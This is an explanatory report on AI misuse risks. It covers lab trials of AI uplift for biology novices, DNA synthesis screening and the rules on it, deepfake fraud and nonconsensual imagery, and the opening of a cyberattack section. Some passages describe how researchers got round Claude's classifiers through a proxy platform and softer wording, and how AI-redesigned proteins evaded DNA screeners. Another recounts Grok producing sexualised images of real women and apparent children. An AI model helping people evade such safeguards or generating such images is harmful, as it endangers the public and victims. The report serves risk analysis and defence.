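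A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks suggests why. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint study by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, followed the AI group through the DNA task. The original paper had counted 56 people as asking for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones in the lab. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

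The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and a novice had little chance of noticing. An expert may see that a wrong answer looks odd and ask again, while a beginner loses days trying it in the lab.

Suppose all 31 people with unworkable plans had received good advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate. About 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably high, because the people who planned correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. Still, it shows how better answers alone could give chatbot users a large advantage that they did not have in the study.

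Practical difficulty still mattered, since 17 of the 29 who had a workable plan failed. The AI group asked for correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group, so the models' mistakes may have cancelled out their benefits without leaving people worse off than a search engine would.

Low use of the models is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped them find the fault. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The evidence best fits a mixture of the real difficulty of the lab work and wrong advice that beginners could not recognise. Of the two, better models can fix the wrong advice.

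### The argument from practical skill

Sceptics say that biology is a craft learned through practice. Laboratories fail to repeat each other's published experiments, new students need months of supervision, and much of what makes an experiment work never appears in print. On this view, a better chatbot gives people better instructions but not the skill to carry them out, so most people who want to do harm will fail in the laboratory.

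Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that this treats very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn basic manual techniques, weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They think the simplest route to biological harm needs only the basic skills. They point out that 131,500 people in the United States earned degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that high-school students do this kind of work in competitions.

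Unlike students, a lone attacker has no teacher, so the Active Site trial, whose participants also had none, is better evidence. Most participants learned one supposedly difficult technique within eight weeks, with or without AI. Yet about 19 in 20 could not complete all three core tasks, even in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. Individual skills may be easy to learn while completing a series of them remains hard.

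If the danger comes from a few able and persistent people, the trial's average result for paid volunteers could also understate it. Volunteers who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, while earlier experience with biology made no measurable difference.

Those who expect more from AI also point out that models can now look at a photograph of an experiment, help find the fault and suggest a correction. So far there is better evidence that models help people correct errors than that they help by interpreting images. Zhang and colleagues found that models greatly increased how often novices corrected major errors in their written work. Pictures showed no clear benefit in the Active Site trial, and the Los Alamos volunteers found the version of ChatGPT that used video and voice distracting. All of this evidence comes from models that are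 now more than a year old.

Chatbots' advice seems to have improved since then. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that caused the DNA task to fail in 2025, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. The second change may matter more for novices, who often don't know the right words.

Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and worked at the bench. An attacker would need access to this equipment and someone to look after it, so for now automation helps established laboratories more than a person working at home.

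### What is known about the newest models

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. A company could respond to the results by tightening a released model's safeguards, but not if the model's weights are already public.

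In the meantime, most of what is known comes from developers, whose classifications are easy to misread because OpenAI's High level for biology can reflect either test results or only caution. In June 2025 an OpenAI executive said that some successors of its o3 model would probably reach that level, as Fortune (2025) reported. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent soon afterwards, it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also treats GPT-5.6, released in August 2026, as High. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is specialised for biology, it reported that the model's test results met the High threshold but not the Critical one.

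Anthropic has run small trials with human participants using Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials found notable uplift for novices on acquiring biological weapons and contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants, so their results suggest a risk but don't measure it reliably.

The latest outside test, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), describes OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". OpenAI's own tests are focusing less on novices. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights new tests of whether the model can predict experimental results, invent computational methods and carry out simulated laboratory work by itself.

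In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research with Claude. The users were scientists rather than novices, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

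## AI-designed biology and the help it gives trained scientists

The scientists in Anthropic's cases raise a different worry from the novices in the laboratory trials. A novice needs help to copy a known virus, which trained people can already do, so the danger is that AI lets more people do it. The worry about trained scientists is that AI helps them make something new faster, such as a toxin or a virus with properties that no natural version has.

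The risk that AI helps novices and the risk that it helps experts require largely separate evidence. A trial of novices doesn't measure what an expert gains, and a safeguard that blocks textbook questions hardly affects an expert who already knows the answers. Besides chatbots, experts can use *biological design tools*, which are models trained on biological data that predict or propose proteins or genomes.

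### How biological design tools work

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a scientist can write a protein as a string of letters. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA can also be written as a string, using only four letters. A genome is an organism's full set of genetic instructions.

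Many design tools learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text. The developer hides part of a real sequence and trains the model to guess the missing letters. After millions of sequences, the model has learned which combinations occur in nature. Those patterns carry information about function, because natural selection has removed most combinations that don't work. Other tools learn from proteins whose three-dimensional shapes scientists have measured.

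AI biology tools differ in what they produce and in the risks they pose. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) separates tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape and mainly helps people understand existing biology, from generative models that propose new proteins. It puts genome-scale models such as Evo, which can propose whole systems of genes, in a third category. All of these tools produce a computer file, and someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works.

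In 2025 researchers tested genomes that Evo models had helped design for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and several produced working viruses. This is the clearest public evidence that AI can help write a complete viral genome and not just a single protein. But those phages have very small genomes and don't infect people, and Evo's developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The result doesn't show that a model could do the same for a human virus.

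Because someone has to test the designs, even a low success rate is worth far more to a laboratory than to someone without one. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each protein a tool proposes has an independent 10% chance of working and a team tests 20 of them:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A person who cannot make or test proteins has 20 files, of which about two probably work, and no way of telling which two.

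### How companies screen DNA orders

Most laboratories that want a new piece of DNA send the sequence to a company that makes and ships the molecule. Some own a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA on the spot. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the main chokepoint for preventing misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

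A careful DNA supplier uses software to compare the requested sequence with a list of *sequences of concern*, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and flag close matches. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and, for a flagged order, checks whether they have a legitimate use for it. It can then fill, refuse or report the order.

Companies began this screening voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010.

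Screening software that looks for close matches can miss a protein that does the same job as a known one but has a different sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025 by a team led by Microsoft, tested whether AI could exploit this weakness. The researchers used open-source design software to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, which the screening tools could not detect reliably. The team then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection, especially of the versions most likely to keep their original function.

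The project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for two years, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, a Microsoft interview about the project, gives the aim as getting the tools patched "quickly and quietly". Software companies often handle security flaws this way, and the repair is an encouraging precedent. But the altered proteins existed only on computers, so the study measured whether the screening tools would notice them, not how many would have been harmful.

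The patched screening tools have held up fairly well since. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) gave four of them a harder test. Two performed robustly without changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still calls for new methods that rely less on sequence, because design tools will keep improving.

One candidate safeguard is a watermark such as Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that marks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that also works on biological threats.) A watermark would help a supplier recognise designs from tools that include it, but would do little about tools whose makers leave it out or open-weight tools whose users remove it.

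Many suppliers may not screen orders at all, which is probably a bigger weakness at present than AI redesign. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it, and because the largest suppliers generally do screen, the share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of suppliers that screen.

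Membership of the industry's own screening body does not guarantee that a supplier will stop a dangerous order. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. The testers did not need AI to redesign anything. Better software would help with part of this problem, and so would more careful checks on customers.

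### Where screening is compulsory

The strongest rule now in place, a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026, covers only recipients of US federal life-science funding. They must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what certification involves. Suppliers must use a screening tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

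The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is much stricter than the 2024 framework it replaces, which relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. But it doesn't bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of US research on human pathogens outside federal funding at about 25%. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but one that sells only to private buyers can save money by not screening.

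*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese the mixed views that specialists gave *Science* on the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch.

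Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and an open letter in June, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called for the same. A California bill on gene synthesis suppliers and equipment became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). With some exceptions, the May version barred manufacturers from making or selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). If the final law kept that wording, it refers to a framework that the federal government has since replaced.

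Elsewhere the rules are voluntary or unfinished. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary for both suppliers and customers. In August, ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening for every supplier in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, though some of its largest suppliers say they follow the industry consortium's standards.

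American rules can also affect foreign suppliers. Buyers in the United States make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want to sell to them would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy will affect fewer orders because it covers only part of that market.

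### What Anthropic found scientists doing

An AI company may see research while a scientist is still planning it, much earlier than screening would catch an order for DNA. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes the proposal as *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it new or enhanced properties and in this case could have made the virus more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such work can also lead to better vaccines and treatments.

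The researchers' military connection mattered as well as the content. The application presented them as civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon from the results (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

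Blocking the request did not end the research. Anthropic traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit outputs from the same research, which were described in terms that sounded less worrying.

The other four cases show different amounts of help. A researcher on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only weak models because classifiers blocked high-risk work on the stronger ones, and Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical. By contrast, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. It helped with the scientific planning as well as the prose, and the classifiers did not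 stop it.

The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins that the users presented mainly as medical. The classifier let most of it through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. Such a filter can work as planned and still miss an expert working on something new. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

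These cases are good evidence that scientists linked to governments want American models enough to get round restrictions, but much weaker evidence of weapons programmes. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists, and does not assert that they intended harm or present the cases as signs of an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

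Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, went further and called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published evidence doesn't establish that description, though he may have other reasons for it. Outsiders cannot check his claim because Anthropic withheld the names, countries and exact agents.

### Why the assurance of 2025 lapsed

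Anthropic used to argue that a model that failed at the component tasks of dangerous biological research was unlikely to be much use to an expert for the whole. In its tests, 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with such research. The company could therefore aim its safeguards mostly at novices, for whom it already thought the risk was high enough to need them.

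Newer models can do many complex research tasks, so test results no longer give a reason to be confident that a model would not help someone build a weapon. Passing the tests does not show that it would help, though, since real research includes much that a test leaves out. Anthropic says the evidence is "no longer certain", and it restricted a wide range of dual-use biology on Claude Fable 5 as a precaution.

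So no one has yet measured how much AI helps experts. A trial could measure this by having experienced scientists work with and without AI on harmless research problems of realistic difficulty.

### Is design the hard part?

People who think AI design tools change the risk point out that skilled laboratories can already turn a known sequence into a virus. Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and later reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA. For such laboratories, knowing which new sequence would work is a larger part of the remaining difficulty. The phage genomes are the best evidence that AI can supply some of that knowledge. The *Science* study also showed that freely available tools can produce designs that screeners were not ready for.

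Their opponents reply that design is the easy part. Someone still has to produce the agent, test it, keep it stable and deliver it, and AI helps much less with those steps. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet when it sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill. Anthrax occurs in nature, so a better design tool would not have fixed the cult's problem. The Soviet programme Biopreparat did develop working biological weapons, but it employed thousands of researchers.

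Both sides can be right about different people. Take invented figures for two groups that each have a 10% chance of finding a workable new design. A state laboratory has a 90% chance of managing everything after that, and a small group has a 2% chance. If AI raises the chance of a workable design to 30%:

state laboratory: 10% × 90% = 9%, rising to 30% × 90% = 27%

small group: 10% × 2% = 0.2%, rising to 30% × 2% = 0.6%

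The chance triples for both, but the state gains 18 percentage points and the small group gains less than half a point. A small group that copies a natural agent gains nothing from better design, because it skips the design step.

The risk would be greater if AI also improved the later steps, such as production and delivery. Mehta and Hopkins argue that generative AI now affects nearly every stage of weapons development, from first ideas to dispersal, and that automated laboratories add to the effect. But AI can affect a stage while leaving most of its difficulty in place, and the public evidence that AI helps is much better for design than for production or delivery.

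### States or small groups

Present evidence suggests that design tools help well-equipped programmes most. Weber says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and he wants to keep their researchers from using the most capable models. Anthropic's cases fit his concern better than fears of a lone terrorist, because the users were professionals and several of the projects had state support.

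A government with a biological weapon may still be afraid to use it, because the disease can spread back to its own country and a victim that identifies the attacker can retaliate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or identifying who was responsible, as a deterrent in its own right. A small group that wants mass death, or expects to die, is harder to deter.

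The best evidence that one trained person can carry out a deadly biological attack is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent them and acted alone, although he died before any trial and some scientists have disputed the case against him. If the FBI was right, the killer already had the expertise, equipment and material that most terrorists lack. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is thinking of skilled people acting alone when he urges suppliers to screen every customer.

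Screening works much better against that threat than against a state. A government can make its own DNA, or give its laboratory a respectable name and a plausible reason for an order. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against an epidemic whether a state or a lone scientist started it or it arose naturally.

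## Deepfakes: harm that is complete once the file exists

Someone who makes a deepfake doesn't need a supplier, because the file the model produces is itself the harmful object. Engineered viruses and bombs require materials, so a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a shopkeeper can report a customer who buys a suspicious amount of a chemical.

Deepfakes are also the easiest of the four scenarios to study, because police and charities already count the victims. One deepfake seldom hurts more than one person or company, so to cause a catastrophe, people would have to make enormous numbers of them or release one when nobody had time to check it.

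### What counts as a deepfake

Brightening a photograph doesn't make it a deepfake, because the picture still shows what happened. Pasting a politician into a crowd by hand is forgery, but it isn't a deepfake because it doesn't use AI. A comedian's AI video of a president singing isn't a deepfake as long as viewers can tell what it is, and neither is synthetic video with a clear label, but either can become one when somebody reposts it without the context or label.

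Regulators use the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) applies it to any image, video or audio that someone has edited or generated with AI. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required a label on such material.

Labeling a deepfake as fake helps people who would otherwise be fooled, but it does little for a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body. The picture can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

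### Impersonation fraud

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer, asking for secret payments. The employee suspected a scam until a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totaling about US$25 million.

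This case is unusually good evidence of uplift because the same person distrusted a written message but believed a video call. The company could probably have stopped the fraud without any new technology by requiring staff to call back on a known number before making a large payment.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its annual count of internet crime complaints, was the first to include a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), Americans filed 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of all reported losses. The average AI-related complaint involved roughly $40,000, about twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans.

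These figures cover AI of every kind, including written messages, so the share that involved deepfakes is smaller. But a victim who never realises that a voice was synthetic will not mention AI, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the numbers may be too low. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI losses, but only 7% of what Americans lost to all investment scams. The complaints also don't show how many of these frauds would have worked without AI, so the $893 million lost to fraud involving AI doesn't measure how much AI added to those losses.

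### Sexual images without consent

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, and the estimate does not separate edits of real photographs from pictures of invented people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited the feature to paying users, then said it had stopped such edits of real people.

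"Nudifier" sites had offered this for years. Grok made it free to a mass audience, which suggests that one company's product decision can matter more than a technical advance. Because Grok ran on the company's own computers, the company could restrict it within weeks.

The best figures on children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken offline. In 2025 it identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

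The rise is real, but its size is hard to measure. If the number of videos grew by more than 3,400 in 2025 while the total grew by only 14%, the number of still images must have fallen, so the comparison with 2026 starts from a low base. The counts also depend on where analysts look. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that AI material is still a comparatively small share of what the charity handles.

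Reports from children are also rising. In the first half of 2026, a British removal service received 420 reports from children about sexual images they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may not have involved AI.

### Political forgery

Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. The man who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Biden still won the primary. The US telecoms regulator fined Kramer $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

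A forger can gain more from timing than from quality. Just before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It appeared during the legally required pause in campaigning, when he and the press could do little to respond. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

No official body seems to count political deepfakes the way the FBI counts fraud. The closest thing to a census covers sexual deepfakes of politicians. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

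"Associated with" covers several kinds of search result. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22, the researchers found a page that combined the member's portrait or biography with a link to a nudifier, a tool for making such images. Other results were search-engine traces of pages that no longer existed or may never have held anything. The share of women members with live images is therefore closer to 3% than to one in six. Still, the pages with nudifier links encourage visitors to make new images, and the researchers found them across all the major political groups. Deepfakes of this kind can drive women out of public life even if they deceive no voters.

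### How detectors work and why they fail

A detector is usually a model trained on thousands of genuine and fake examples. It looks for traces of generation, such as unnatural patterns among neighbouring pixels or lip movements that do not quite match the sound.

A new deepfake generator leaves different traces from the ones the detector was trained to find. Messaging apps can also remove traces, because they compress videos by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss, and the traces are often in that detail.

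*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that people had circulated online in 2024. The best open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on older laboratory tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. The tools that made these deepfakes are already old, so a detector that does well on this test may still struggle with deepfakes from current generators.

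Even a good detector is of limited use for checking everything on a large platform. Suppose 1,000 of a million videos are deepfakes, and a detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos:

deepfakes flagged: 1,000 × 95% = 950

genuine videos flagged: 999,000 × 5% = 49,950

Fewer than 2% of the flagged videos would be fake. If half of all the videos were fake, 95% of the flagged ones would be. Detectors are therefore much more useful to a bank that already suspects a caller than to a platform that wants to scan every upload.

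### Signed records and watermarks

A camera or program can attach evidence of where a file came from, as an alternative to detecting fakes. In the most widely backed system, Content Credentials, the camera or program writes a short record of how it made the file. It also computes a *hash*, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and the file hasn't changed since.

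A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file, but not whether the scene was what it seemed. The person in a signed photograph could be an actor, for example. The signed record is also stored alongside the image, and many platforms remove it when a user uploads the file.

A *watermark* is part of the content itself. The generator makes tiny changes throughout the image or sound that people don't notice but the matching detection software can find, often after some compression. A watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool handled the file, though the tool may only have tidied up a real photograph.

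People can learn much less from an unmarked file than from a marked one. If 200 of every 1,000 images come from AI and 70% of those carry a mark that survives, then 60 of the 860 unmarked images, or 7%, come from AI. A missing mark is therefore mildly reassuring for a randomly chosen picture. But a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark, so a missing mark proves almost nothing either way about a suspicious recording that appears the night before an election.

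Since August, EU law has required generators new to the market to include machine-readable marks. Older ones had until 2 December, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This should make casual fakes easier to spot.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake, without anyone having to make a deepfake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the *liar's dividend* in 2019.

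The best experimental evidence is mixed. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults text or video reports of real political scandals. Some participants also saw a statement from the politician dismissing the report as misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician when the report was text, but not when it was video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video, so the video result may no longer hold.

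In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been abroad for months after a stroke when the government released a video of his New Year's address for 2019. He looked stiff, and opponents suggested the video was a deepfake. Within days soldiers attempted a coup, saying the address had strengthened doubts about his fitness to govern. Later analyses found no evidence that the video was fake. The episode shows that suspicion of a deepfake can worsen a crisis, although the country was already tense and the soldiers might have acted anyway.

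Signed records help an honest person prove that a recording is real, but many recordings of abuse come from bystanders whose phones don't sign what they record. If the public learns to expect a signature, officials may find it easier to dismiss unsigned footage.

### Why the ability is hard to remove

An image model can draw an astronaut on a horse even if its training data contained no such picture, because it has learned about astronauts and horses separately and can combine them. In the same way, a model that can draw naked bodies and a particular person's face can combine them into a fake nude of that person. The training data does not need to include pictures of the victim, since the user supplies the photograph.

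A developer could leave nudity out of the training data, though this would make the model somewhat less useful for medicine and art. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company loosened it in the next version two weeks later. People who wanted nudity could still use the earlier version, which was already on their computers.

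Commercial services now use such models. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two large nudifier sites sent users' photos to a model the sites labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Banning the tools

The EU banned nudifiers after the outrage over Grok (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

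The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids developers to market a system meant for making realistic intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also forbids marketing a general system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images, unless the developer has taken reasonable precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse or filtering its output. It does not forbid building a model that is technically able to make them. Using any system to make such material is banned, but the wider AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from its duties on users, so national criminal law has to deal with most individuals.

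The ban applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover realistic pictures of someone partly undressed, so it probably excludes many of the bikini edits that caused the outrage.

Campaigners disagree about how to regulate open models. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) called for liability only for systems without adequate safeguards, so that the ban would not endanger open-source development. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well, and to place duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts. Nudifier sites already have copies of open models, so pressure on the businesses that keep those sites running looks more likely to work soon.

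On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide, so even perfect enforcement in Europe would affect only about a sixth of their traffic. None of the ten sites Mantzarlis tested rejected a realistic picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The picture was of an invented person, to avoid abusing a real one, so the test doesn't prove the sites broke the law. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with photographs donated by volunteers.

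NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that one site under Estonian law appeared to have gone offline, and that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop such tools spreading. One day into the ban, it is too early to call it a failure.

### Taking images down

The United States has concentrated on publication. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images, real or fake, without consent. The criminal ban applied at once, while platforms had a year to prepare, according to National Law Review (2026). Platforms must now offer a way to request removal and act on a valid request within 48 hours. EU law sets no such fixed deadline.

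The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platform rules on 19 May 2026 (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). It has since sent warning letters to 12 nudifier companies and says each violation could cost them up to $53,088. Its enforcement so far appears to consist of such warnings.

One complaint in the letters was that the companies gave victims no way to ask for images to be removed from their platforms. A nudifier could address that complaint by adding a request form and still go on making images. The removal rule also helps only after a victim has found the picture, and someone who saved a copy can post it again elsewhere.

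### Whether deepfakes are a catastrophic risk

One argument for including deepfakes is scale. If anyone can cheaply imitate anyone else, banks, courts and families may no longer be able to rely on a voice or a face, and that loss would be hard to reverse. The other is timing, because a single forgery could do great damage if it reached a government during a nuclear crisis or voters just before a close election.

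Actual cases so far have been much milder. When hackers spread a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender in March 2022, he answered with a real one and the army fought on. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023 moved the US stock market by a fraction of a percent for a few minutes. Both fakes were crude by current standards, so they are weak evidence about what a better forgery would do. But in both cases people recovered by checking with other sources, which works however good the fake is, as long as there is time to check.

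The financial losses are also far from catastrophic. The AI-related losses in the FBI's count would have to grow more than two hundredfold to reach $200 billion, about where OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm begins. On present evidence, deepfakes count as a catastrophic risk only as a possible trigger for something else, such as a war.

Companies direct their strictest testing at the risks on such lists, so deepfakes are tested less strictly when they are left off. A developer could meet every safety threshold for biology and hacking and still release an image editor that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls.

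## Cyberattacks on critical systems

A cyberattack can close a hospital or, at worst, cut off a city's electricity. Unlike someone making a deepfake, the attacker has to find a weakness in someone else's computers and a way to get from those computers to a critical system.

### How an attack works

A software *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow. For example, a clinic's website might require a password on its first page but not on the page that shows test results. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the program's developers don't know about, so called because they have had no time to repair it. Many attackers don't need a zero-day because they can log in with a stolen password or use a known flaw that the victim has not repaired.

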